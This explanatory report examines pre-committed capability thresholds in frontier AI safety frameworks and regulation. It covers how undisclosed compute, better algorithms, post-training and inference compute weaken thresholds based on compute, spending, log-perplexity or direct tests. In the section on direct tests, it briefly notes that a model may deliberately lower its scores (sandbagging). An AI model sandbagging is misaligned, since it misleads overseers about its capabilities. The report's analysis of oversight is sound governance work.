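# Pre-committed capability thresholds for scaling frontier AI when key inputs are hidden

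## What a pre-committed threshold is and where hidden inputs enter it

A pre-committed capability threshold is a rule, set before the test results are known, that certain results will stop, slow or place conditions on the further scaling of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems have written most of these rules for themselves, in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. The AI company Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own, and four more have joined them since. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

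A pre-committed threshold requires a test and a limit that the result must not cross. It also depends on quantities that the person applying it might not observe, most importantly the computing power used to build the model. These quantities are hidden inputs.

### How a frontier model is made

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the weights after every batch to improve the predictions. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The developer sets the model tasks, such as programming problems, scores its attempts, and shifts the weights towards whatever earned a high score. Work on a model after pretraining is called post-training, and developers increasingly look to it for gains, according to heise online's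 *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of this year's International AI Safety Report.

Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but using more computing power on a task often improves the results. The model can use that power to write out a long chain of reasoning, try several solutions or work for hours with software tools. The computing power it uses on a task is called inference compute.

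Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days.

The raw count leaves out progress in method. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with half the operations, each operation is worth twice as much as before. Effective compute corrects for this:

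effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms

A fourfold rise in effective compute can therefore come from four times the operations with unchanged methods, twice the operations with methods twice as good, or better methods alone. Anthropic similarly defined "scaling" in 2023 as a broad increase in a system's capabilities through more training compute or better algorithms.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. It consists of tasks, a scoring method and a decision about how much help the model gets. The amount of help matters because the same weights can score very differently with another prompt, better tools, some fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) or more inference compute. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability. Without it, a low score may understate what the model can do.

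### The anatomy of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In what he calls an "if-then commitment", a developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development if it needs time to add them. His worked example, which concerns advice on weapons, includes most of the parts that any such rule needs.

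The danger level, which Karnofsky calls the tripwire, is the capability at which scaling should not continue without stronger safeguards. His example is the ability to give a malicious person interactive advice that leaves them with a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In his notes, he says that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent, and that the person would have a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

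Evaluators have to measure that capability indirectly, because the decisive experiment would have novices build and release a weapon. The most faithful substitute that Karnofsky considers is a laboratory trial in which participants attempt the hardest steps of the work on a harmless stand-in. An approach that takes fewer resources has a human expert play the role of a future model over chat, then turns the transcripts into quick automated tests. Plain questions about chemistry and biology take the fewest resources. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, though one that does well may still be a long way from doing so.

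Easy tests therefore reassure only while models fail them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed pairing each danger level with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons advice, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire safe task of equal difficulty. If a model passes, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous capability, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as if it probably has it. In 2024 he judged even the best models to be far from the danger level. By February 2025, METR records, OpenAI described versions of its deep research system, before safeguards, as close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

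The promised response can begin before a model reaches the danger level. The evaluation result at which it begins is the trigger level, and the distance between the trigger level and the danger level is the safety margin (Karnofsky's "buffer"). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) served a similar purpose by committing the company to act as though a model had passed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

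In response, Karnofsky would have the developer release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or keep the model. He thinks this would most likely mean pausing development once warning signs appear.

The primer gives little space to the test schedule and the amendment clause, which the companies' own documents cover in more detail. The test schedule sets how much a model may change, or how much time may pass, before someone has to test it again. Under the amendment clause in Anthropic's version 2.2, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes, the board approved them after consulting a separate trust, and the company published the new text before it took effect.

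METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. Eight correspond to parts of an if-then commitment. The other, some form of internal or external accountability, appears in all twelve.

| Part of the commitment | Element METR looked for | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger level | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Measure | Elicitation of full capability | 7 |
| Test schedule | Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
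| Promised response | Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Promised response | Security of model weights | 11 |
| Promised response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Promised response | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Amendment clause | Process for updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies provide for changing their policy, but only eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to testing that brings out the model's full capability. These counts show which provisions are present but little about how strong they are. For example, G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, and the chip maker NVIDIA are both counted as giving conditions for halting development. G42 writes that further development "must be paused" if it cannot reach the necessary level of security, while NVIDIA refers to mechanisms for pausing "when necessary". The comparison is also partly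 out of date, because Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with a rewritten one in February 2026.

### Why commit in advance, and what it costs

A company that waits for a result before deciding what it means will make that decision under commercial pressure, with a finished product in hand and competitors close behind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, makes the milder claim that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc, and the benefits and risks may be harder to weigh. A company that commits in advance still faces the commercial pressure, but to give in to it, the company must break or rewrite a published rule, where before it could have interpreted an ambiguous result in its own favor.

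The other main reason is predictability. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and a company that knows which capability will require them can start hiring and spending early. Anthropic said publicly that its security and other safety teams had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next standards in time. Regulators and business customers can also plan around a published threshold. Karnofsky's primer adds a political advantage. People who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who think it will never arrive can agree on the same rule, since the second group should expect the rule to cost little more than the tests.

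The drawback of committing in advance is that the people writing the rule do so when they know least. Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded levels from biosafety, but acknowledged that the higher AI levels deal with systems nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that exist. In 2023 it therefore defined only the current level and the next one, and promised to define the evaluations for each further level before training models of the level below it. Karnofsky likewise warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived after a year or two.

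An amendment clause lets a company use some of that lost knowledge, but it weakens the commitment. Magic, a company that builds coding models, sets its trigger by a score on programming benchmarks and reserves the right to raise it if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe. That is reasonable, but a company would also want to raise the trigger once it began to constrain its work. To guard against misuse, Magic's board must approve any change, with advice from outside experts. A rule with no amendment clause would be firmer, but the company would have to keep applying it even after learning that it measured the wrong thing.

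### Where unobserved compute enters

Take a rule that mentions only capability: if a model gives novices substantial help with weapons, stop. Compute still enters it in five places.

Hidden inputs enter most openly through the test schedule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed that way. It defined this as either a fourfold rise in effective compute, judged from automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Naver, a South Korean internet company, plans to test every quarter, and sooner if performance has risen sixfold, with the amount of computing as a possible indicator. An Anthropic estimate that appears in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* puts growth in the effective training compute of the world's most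 capable model at about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes a little under five months. An outside auditor who estimated threefold growth since the last assessment, when the true figure was sixfold, would wrongly conclude that no new assessment was due.

The safety margin depends on compute because it has to cover whatever growth the schedule allows. If one measures capability by the effective compute behind it, the condition is roughly

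danger level ÷ trigger level ≥ growth between tests × understatement by the test

Suppose that effective compute can grow fourfold before the next test, and that weak elicitation makes a model look as though it had a third of its actual effective compute. The danger level must then be at least twelve times the trigger level, or twenty-four times if growth between tests is really eightfold. The elicitation factor should include inference compute, since a model that fails a task on the evaluator's budget may succeed on an attacker's. OpenAI therefore tests at the highest-capability settings but, according to a passage METR quotes, still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. The danger level in Anthropic's 2023 policy depended partly on training cost. A model counted as dangerous if it could do certain things immediately, or after post-training that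 cost less than 1 percent of its total training cost, and nobody can check the post-training condition without knowing that total.

Hidden inputs also affect extrapolation. A developer deciding whether to begin a larger training run usually predicts the next model's capabilities by relating past results to past compute and extending the line. Suppose a score rose by 20 points from one model to the next. If the newer model had ten times the effective compute, another tenfold increase should add another 20 points. If it had only about three times as much, a tenfold increase should add about 40. Overestimating the compute behind past progress therefore makes the next step look safer than it is. The straight line is itself a generous assumption, and outsiders have very little data for drawing it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 AI systems, found only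 seven with both an estimate of training compute and METR's measure of the length of task that a model completes half the time.

Compute also helps determine which developers a rule covers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites regulatory thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in US Executive Order 14110. Some voluntary frameworks use performance instead. G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold if it scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have placed definitively below that threshold. This test needs no FLOP figure, but G42 inherits any error in the evaluation of the outside model. A voluntary rule also covers only the developers that adopt it. When last updated, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, listed six organisations that had signed the Seoul commitments but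 not yet published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Finally, some commitments depend on what rivals are doing. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments may include an escape clause, which lets a company stop adhering if someone outside the commitment is close to building more capable models. To invoke it honestly, the company needs to estimate the capabilities of a competitor's unfinished model, and so the compute and methods going into it. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured the risk of its own models against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, so that a dangerous model elsewhere could not excuse one at Anthropic. A later wording, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, made rivals' compute relevant in a different way. One threshold for automated AI research was an actual or projected rise of about a thousandfold, within a year, in the effective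 training compute of the world's most capable model, whoever developed it.

### Hidden from outsiders, or unknown to everyone

Developers keep some of these inputs secret, while others are still open questions, so the remedies differ. A developer knows, or can work out from its own records, how many operations a training run took, what hardware it used and how long it lasted. It also knows how much of the work was reinforcement learning and how much inference compute its evaluators allowed. Outsiders often know none of this. In the audit of 62 systems, all 35 with openly available weights had an estimate of training compute, while 19 of the 27 closed ones had none. Disclosure would close much of that gap, and it need not be detailed. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces guidance from a transparency index that developers should report training compute to one significant figure, the type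 and amount of hardware, and the duration of the final run.

Developers themselves don't know some of the inputs, so disclosure would not reveal them. Even the people who devised the algorithms can only estimate the algorithmic multiplier in effective compute. Anthropic explained in version 2.2 that it counted post-training improvements in months because it had no metric for their effect. Developers also can't know which prompts and tools their users will invent next year. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, found that even developers often have difficulty predicting how and why models acquire new capabilities. Whoever writes the rule can respond to this uncertainty only by requiring more frequent tests and a wider margin.

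The same rule can therefore be much easier to apply from inside a company than from outside it. A developer can tell exactly when its raw training compute has quadrupled, but a regulator without access has to infer it, which adds error to whatever uncertainty the developer already had. Every developer also has to infer its competitors' figures, usually without a regulator's power to demand them.

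## Choosing what the rule should measure

A rule can avoid relying on a hidden input by using a measure that does not depend on it. Companies and legislators have used or proposed four main measures: the compute that went into a model, its developer's revenue or spending, its accuracy at predicting text, and its results on direct tests of dangerous capability. Each misses something. They also become available at different times and to different people, so a measure that works well for deciding which companies a law should cover may be of little use for deciding whether to stop a training run.

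### Training compute

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

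California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the since-rescinded Executive Order 14110. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These laws are fairly modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review by the think tank CSIS of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had passed.

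The laws also differ in which phases of training they count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning if they take place before deployment. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but does not mention synthetic data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pretraining. The choice can determine whether a law applies. A developer that spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning is over California's threshold, but would be under it if only pretraining counted.

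Heim and Koessler give three reasons for counting only pretraining compute. First, the scaling laws, observed regularities linking compute to a model's prediction error, describe pretraining compute. Second, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Third, many developers may fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring again after each round would be a heavy burden. The second reason has weakened the most since, because developers now look to post-training for much of their progress.

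More broadly, compute is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. A company that rents out the chips can then confirm the amount used at little cost, without seeing the data or the architecture. Compute is also hard to game, since a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it could lower a benchmark score without giving up much real capability. And because training with more compute costs more, a high threshold exempts most small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming cheap hardware rental.

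Heim and Koessler want to use compute as a first filter because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is imperfect. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. They think a company whose model crosses the compute threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which start by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and go on to a full assessment only if it does.

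*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from the AI company Cohere, argues that cleaner data, better post-training and new architectures can all raise capability without more compute. Its examples include Aya 23, a model with 8 billion weights that outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. The primer also warns that a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, and that regulators may spend their limited attention on models that happen to be above it. The primer draws on a 2024 essay critical of compute thresholds by Sara Hooker, who then headed Cohere's research lab. Cohere builds models, so it has an interest in the outcome.

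The examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare numbers of weights. A small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little, and the small models were also newer. The examples do show that methods improve, and this hidden input weakens a compute threshold more than any other. Suppose methods become three times as efficient every year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's line. The filter would miss the models it was meant to catch, even if every company reported its compute honestly.

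Heim and Koessler accept this and want regulators to revise the threshold, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Lowering the threshold as methods improve keeps it at the same level of capability, but also brings in more and more small developers, because that capability keeps getting cheaper. Raising it makes sense if experience shows that models just above the threshold are harmless, or if society has become better at coping with them.

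Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a compute threshold. The report takes a middle position, describing thresholds as often imperfect but necessary and recommending that lawmakers provide a way to replace the metric itself as well as the number. Being able to replace the metric is sensible for a law that has to last for years. A developer's own commitment needs more protection, because the company that would replace the metric is also the one it constrains, as Magic's amendment clause illustrated.

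The arguments support using training compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not to decide that a model is safe. A model below the threshold may have been built with unusually good methods, and training compute does not account for the tools and inference compute that users add after release.

### A company's revenue or spending

If compute per model is hard to interpret, a law can base its threshold on the company instead. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers, and suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development or on compute. They estimate that five to ten US firms build frontier systems.

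Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of what to avoid is SB 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Critics pointed out that the bill would cover far more than the frontier as compute became cheaper, and its sponsors later added a second condition, that the model cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan think any such trigger has a deeper problem, because modern systems combine several models with other software, and their capabilities depend increasingly on that software and on inference compute, neither of which is counted in a single model's training compute. Some risks also come from the company's conduct, such as handling algorithmic secrets carelessly or failing to notice an employee sabotaging a safety system.

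Spending has practical advantages as a measure where compute is hidden. Auditors already examine company accounts, and the figures exist before the company begins its next training run. A company that refuses to say how it divides its chips between projects still has to report what it spent in total. A spending threshold also doesn't need to change with each new training method, as long as frontier development remains expensive.

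The measure is weakest on that last condition. If methods improve enough, a company far below the spending line can build what only the largest companies could build before. A small company can also fine-tune a powerful model that someone else has released, and obtain most of its capability at a fraction of the cost. And since a company's total spending doesn't distinguish its harmless models from its dangerous ones, it can determine who has to run tests but not when a company should stop scaling.

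Anthropic (2026) combined both kinds of trigger in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a June 2026 proposal to governments. The obligations would apply to a developer that builds models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

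Requiring both conditions rightly exempts a university that trains one large model and a bank that spends heavily on AI but never trains a large model. But each added condition gives developers another way to fall outside the rule. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, $1 billion would buy about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. No real company would get that much, since the price leaves out staff and all the experiments before the final run. Still, an efficient developer with little revenue could pass 10^26 FLOP long before the spending line, and it would then be free of obligations that a larger rival had to meet for a model with a tenth of the compute.

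### Log-perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that does without a compute figure altogether. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If q₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, q₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on through a text of N tokens, then

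log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) ÷ N

A perfect log-perplexity score is zero, which a model would get only if it gave every correct token a probability of one. If it gave every correct token a probability of one half, the score would be 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to this score, so in the second case it would be 2, equivalent to guessing between two equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI published its scores in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The scores come from the company's main evaluation dataset, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. The probabilities below are geometric means and follow from the scores if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

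| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further capabilities of unknown kind |

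The score appeals to people worried about hidden inputs because it reflects the result of pretraining, however the developer achieved it. More operations, cleaner data and better algorithms all lower log-perplexity. A regulator who knows the score therefore needs neither the FLOP count nor an estimate of the algorithmic multiplier. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considered the score much better than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

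A developer can also calculate log-perplexity at any point during pretraining, before teaching the model to follow instructions or use tools. Prediction error changes more smoothly with compute than most test scores do, as Heim and Koessler note, so the developer can also forecast it with some confidence. In principle, a rule could require the developer to stop training on the day the score reached a limit. Pachocki proposes that developers jointly adopt similar limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, although PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date.

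One of the weaknesses Pachocki himself lists is that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which makes their scores hard to compare. Part of the problem is technical, because log-perplexity is an average per token and each developer divides text into tokens with its own tokenizer. If two models make the same total error of 900 units on a 4,000-byte text, the one whose tokenizer splits the text into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, while the one whose tokenizer produces 900 longer tokens scores 1.00 and looks worse. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a comparison of 19 models, found that such differences can affect measured perplexity by up to 21.6 percent. A shift of that size is about 0.2 in log-perplexity, nearly as large as OpenAI's whole improvement of 0.23 from GPT-3.5 to the model behind the mathematical results. The comparison used encyclopedia text,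 so the figure may differ for code, but another company's score can't be compared with OpenAI's without correcting for the tokenizer.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested a remedy, which is to divide the total error by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models in the example then score about 0.32. Suleyman also provided the first direct comparison between companies. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data and got 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the result needed no correction. But Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case.

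A rule based on bits per byte would also have to specify which text to use. In a footnote, Pachocki explains that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The same could be true of another company's new model. A model trained mainly on biology might be dangerous and still predict OpenAI's code badly. A binding limit would also lead developers to prefer a worse score. One way to get it would be to leave text resembling the test data out of pretraining and teach the material afterwards. An auditor could detect this only by examining the training data as well as the score.

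The omission of reasoning is more serious. A model can achieve much more when it works through a problem at length before answering, but its log-perplexity stays the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the scores off OpenAI's graph and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concluded that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 had come almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Under a rule tied to log-perplexity, GPT-5.2 would have counted as nearly the same model as GPT-4 despite that progress.

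Some of the flat stretch may be an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, so an uncorrected change would make the newer models look worse than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Even if the flat stretch is an artefact, perplexity would still miss improvements from reasoning, because Pachocki himself says that reasoning does not reduce it.

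Pachocki's remaining concern is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model would make some errors. If the floor is 0.50, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 percent of the error that can be removed. If the floor is 0.65, the same fall removes 55 percent. Near the floor, small drops in the score would accompany larger gains in ability, so a limit that looked cautious could be far too loose. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction accuracy to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but isn't proportional to it.

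It is therefore hard to tell what capability a given score represents. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know which to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. Mowshowitz adds that scores and mathematical ability improving together doesn't prove that one caused the other, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model's average over thousands of tokens can improve because it has become slightly better at the easy ones, while it still gets the decisive step of a calculation wrong.

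A rule needs a danger level, which log-perplexity scores do not provide. OpenAI's evidence links a few scores on one company's code to capabilities that people recognised afterwards. The next expected capabilities are only 0.06 to 0.08 away from 0.76, so an error of a few hundredths would remove much of the warning. Log-perplexity is much better suited to detecting when a new base model differs enough from the last one to need a fresh examination. For that, a developer only has to compare its own models on the same text with the same token correction, which avoids most of the difficulties of comparing companies.

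### Direct tests of dangerous capability

The remaining option is to test for the dangerous capability itself, as in the weapons tests Karnofsky described. Heim and Koessler consider test results a better guide to risk than compute, but still an imperfect one, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

An evaluator can test a model's capabilities without knowing how much compute was used to train it. If the model can guide an amateur through a dangerous procedure, it makes no difference whether its developer used 10^25 FLOP or 10^27, or whether the ability came from pretraining or reinforcement learning, because the weights already reflect all of that training. The evaluator must choose how much inference compute to allow but can record the amount, so it is hidden only from people who see the score without the test conditions.

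Capability tests have practical drawbacks. Evaluators can test a model only once it exists, which is too late to prevent the training run that produced it. Thorough testing takes a lot of work, and Heim and Koessler point out that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability. A developer may select favorable tests, and either the developer or the model may deliberately lower the model's scores, which researchers call sandbagging. An outside evaluator needs access to the model and enough expertise to look for what the developer missed. Checking a compute figure or a set of accounts is easier.

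Hidden compute comes back when someone asks how long a result remains valid. A finding that a model has a dangerous capability does not expire, but a finding that it lacks one applies only to that model and to the methods the evaluator tried. Suppose a test shows that a model could gain a factor M in effective compute before reaching the danger level, and that effective compute grows by a factor g each year. The result then lasts for roughly

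years of validity = ln M ÷ ln g

An auditor who can see only raw operations may badly overestimate how long a test result lasts. Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If M is four, the auditor would expect the result to last a year. It would last less than five months if effective compute grew 35-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different models and periods, but it shows how a test can be out of date for more than half of its expected life even when the figure for raw compute is correct.

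Effective compute is therefore the natural measure for deciding when to repeat tests, but it is hard to use. Developers have to define it relative to a particular performance measure, such as prediction error or a benchmark score, and the result depends on which one they choose. They must also decide which prompts to allow and whether to measure before or after fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute internally to decide when to test, but recommend against using it for regulation because outsiders lack the necessary access and an agreed method for measuring it.

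A rule could require new tests whenever a developer's log-perplexity score falls by a set amount. This would catch improvements in pretraining without anyone disclosing or estimating FLOP. It would not catch reinforcement learning, so the rule would need a separate condition for that, such as a limit on the compute used for it since the last test.

The rule also needs a fixed date for retesting models whose weights have not changed, because users keep finding better prompts and tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

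These differences favor using each measure for a different purpose. Company size and training compute can determine who has to follow the rule, since both are available before a model exists. Changes in log-perplexity or compute, together with a time limit, can determine when the next test is due. The decision to stop or add safeguards should depend on the direct tests. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published with the company's proposal, follows part of this pattern. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block their deployment based on the results.

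The table shows how the main hidden inputs affect each measure's reliability. Direct tests have two rows because their weakness appears only over time.

| Measure | Undisclosed training compute | Better algorithms or data | More post-training | More inference compute or better tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Defeats the measure | Defeats it, because the same capability takes fewer operations | Included only if the rule counts those phases | Missed |
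| Company revenue or spending | Little effect, if the accounts are reliable | Defeats it when small companies benefit | Included only as part of total spending | Missed when users supply them |
| Log-perplexity | No effect | Included for pretraining, if scores are comparable | Missed | Missed |
| Direct test, on the day | No effect | Included | Included | Included up to what the evaluator tried |
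| Direct test, months later | Hides when a new test is due | Makes the result expire sooner | Makes the result expire sooner | Can defeat it even if the weights are unchanged |

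## Finding or bounding training compute that has not been disclosed

Someone deciding when to repeat a capability test, or predicting what the next model will be able to do, needs a rough estimate of training compute. Usually the estimate only has to show whether compute is above or below the break-even value, where the correct decision changes from "continue" to "stop". Even a very wide range is enough if the break-even value lies outside it.

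### How much is missing

Compute estimates are missing most often for the newest closed models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa's audit up to August 2026, covers 27 closed systems and 35 with open weights. It has no compute estimate for 19 of the closed systems, including every one released in 2026. All 19 have a time horizon, METR's measure of task length, but none of the open-weight systems has one. Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

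A line drawn through those seven would not be a reliable guide. The seven come from a narrow period, and nobody selected them to represent different developers or designs. The line also can't separate the effect of compute from the effects of better algorithms, better data, more inference compute or a change in how METR ran the test.

Costa chose systems he needed for an attempted forecast, along with some of historical importance, and he lists four that he knows are missing, so the 19 out of 27 applies to his selection and not the whole industry. He also used only public evidence, so developers may have much fuller records. However, he counts a system as having an estimate even if the estimate is rough.

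Training compute figures are not missing at random. Whether a figure is available depends on whether the model is closed, on its developer's habits and on its release date, all of which may also be related to how much capability the developer got from each operation. Analyzing only the models with known compute may therefore bias the results as well as make them less precise. Suppose developers stopped publishing compute figures at about the time their methods began to improve quickly. The models with known compute would then mostly be the less efficient ones, and a trend based on them would underestimate what newer models can do with the same compute.

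### An estimate from chips and running time

The simplest outside estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Peak FLOP per second is the manufacturer's figure for one chip. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the chip achieves in practice, since it spends some time waiting for memory or other chips. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, calculates the training compute of ImageGPT, a 2020 model. Its developer reported about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100, which has a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

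Developers of closed frontier models don't usually report chip-days, so an outsider has to estimate them from other evidence, such as electricity supply. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, notes that satellite data can often reveal on-site gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power plant. To estimate how much power a given number of chips needs, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of each chip by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other building loads. An NVIDIA H100, rated at 700 watts, therefore needs about 1.4 kilowatts. A site that can supply 140 megawatts could run roughly 100,000 of them, though not necessarily on a single model.

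This example is invented, except for the utilisation range, which is Epoch AI's figure for typical large training runs. An outsider believes that a developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips and trained a model there for two to four months.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used for this model | 60,000 | 100,000 | 1.7 |
| Peak FLOP per second per chip | 1 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 | 2.0 |
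| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Days of training | 60 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 11 |

Even an outsider who knows the type of chip can't be sure of its peak speed, because chips work faster on less precise numbers and developers don't always report which number format they used. Utilisation is also mostly guesswork. In a separate Epoch AI analysis of what drove the growth of training compute, only 22 models had a utilisation estimate.

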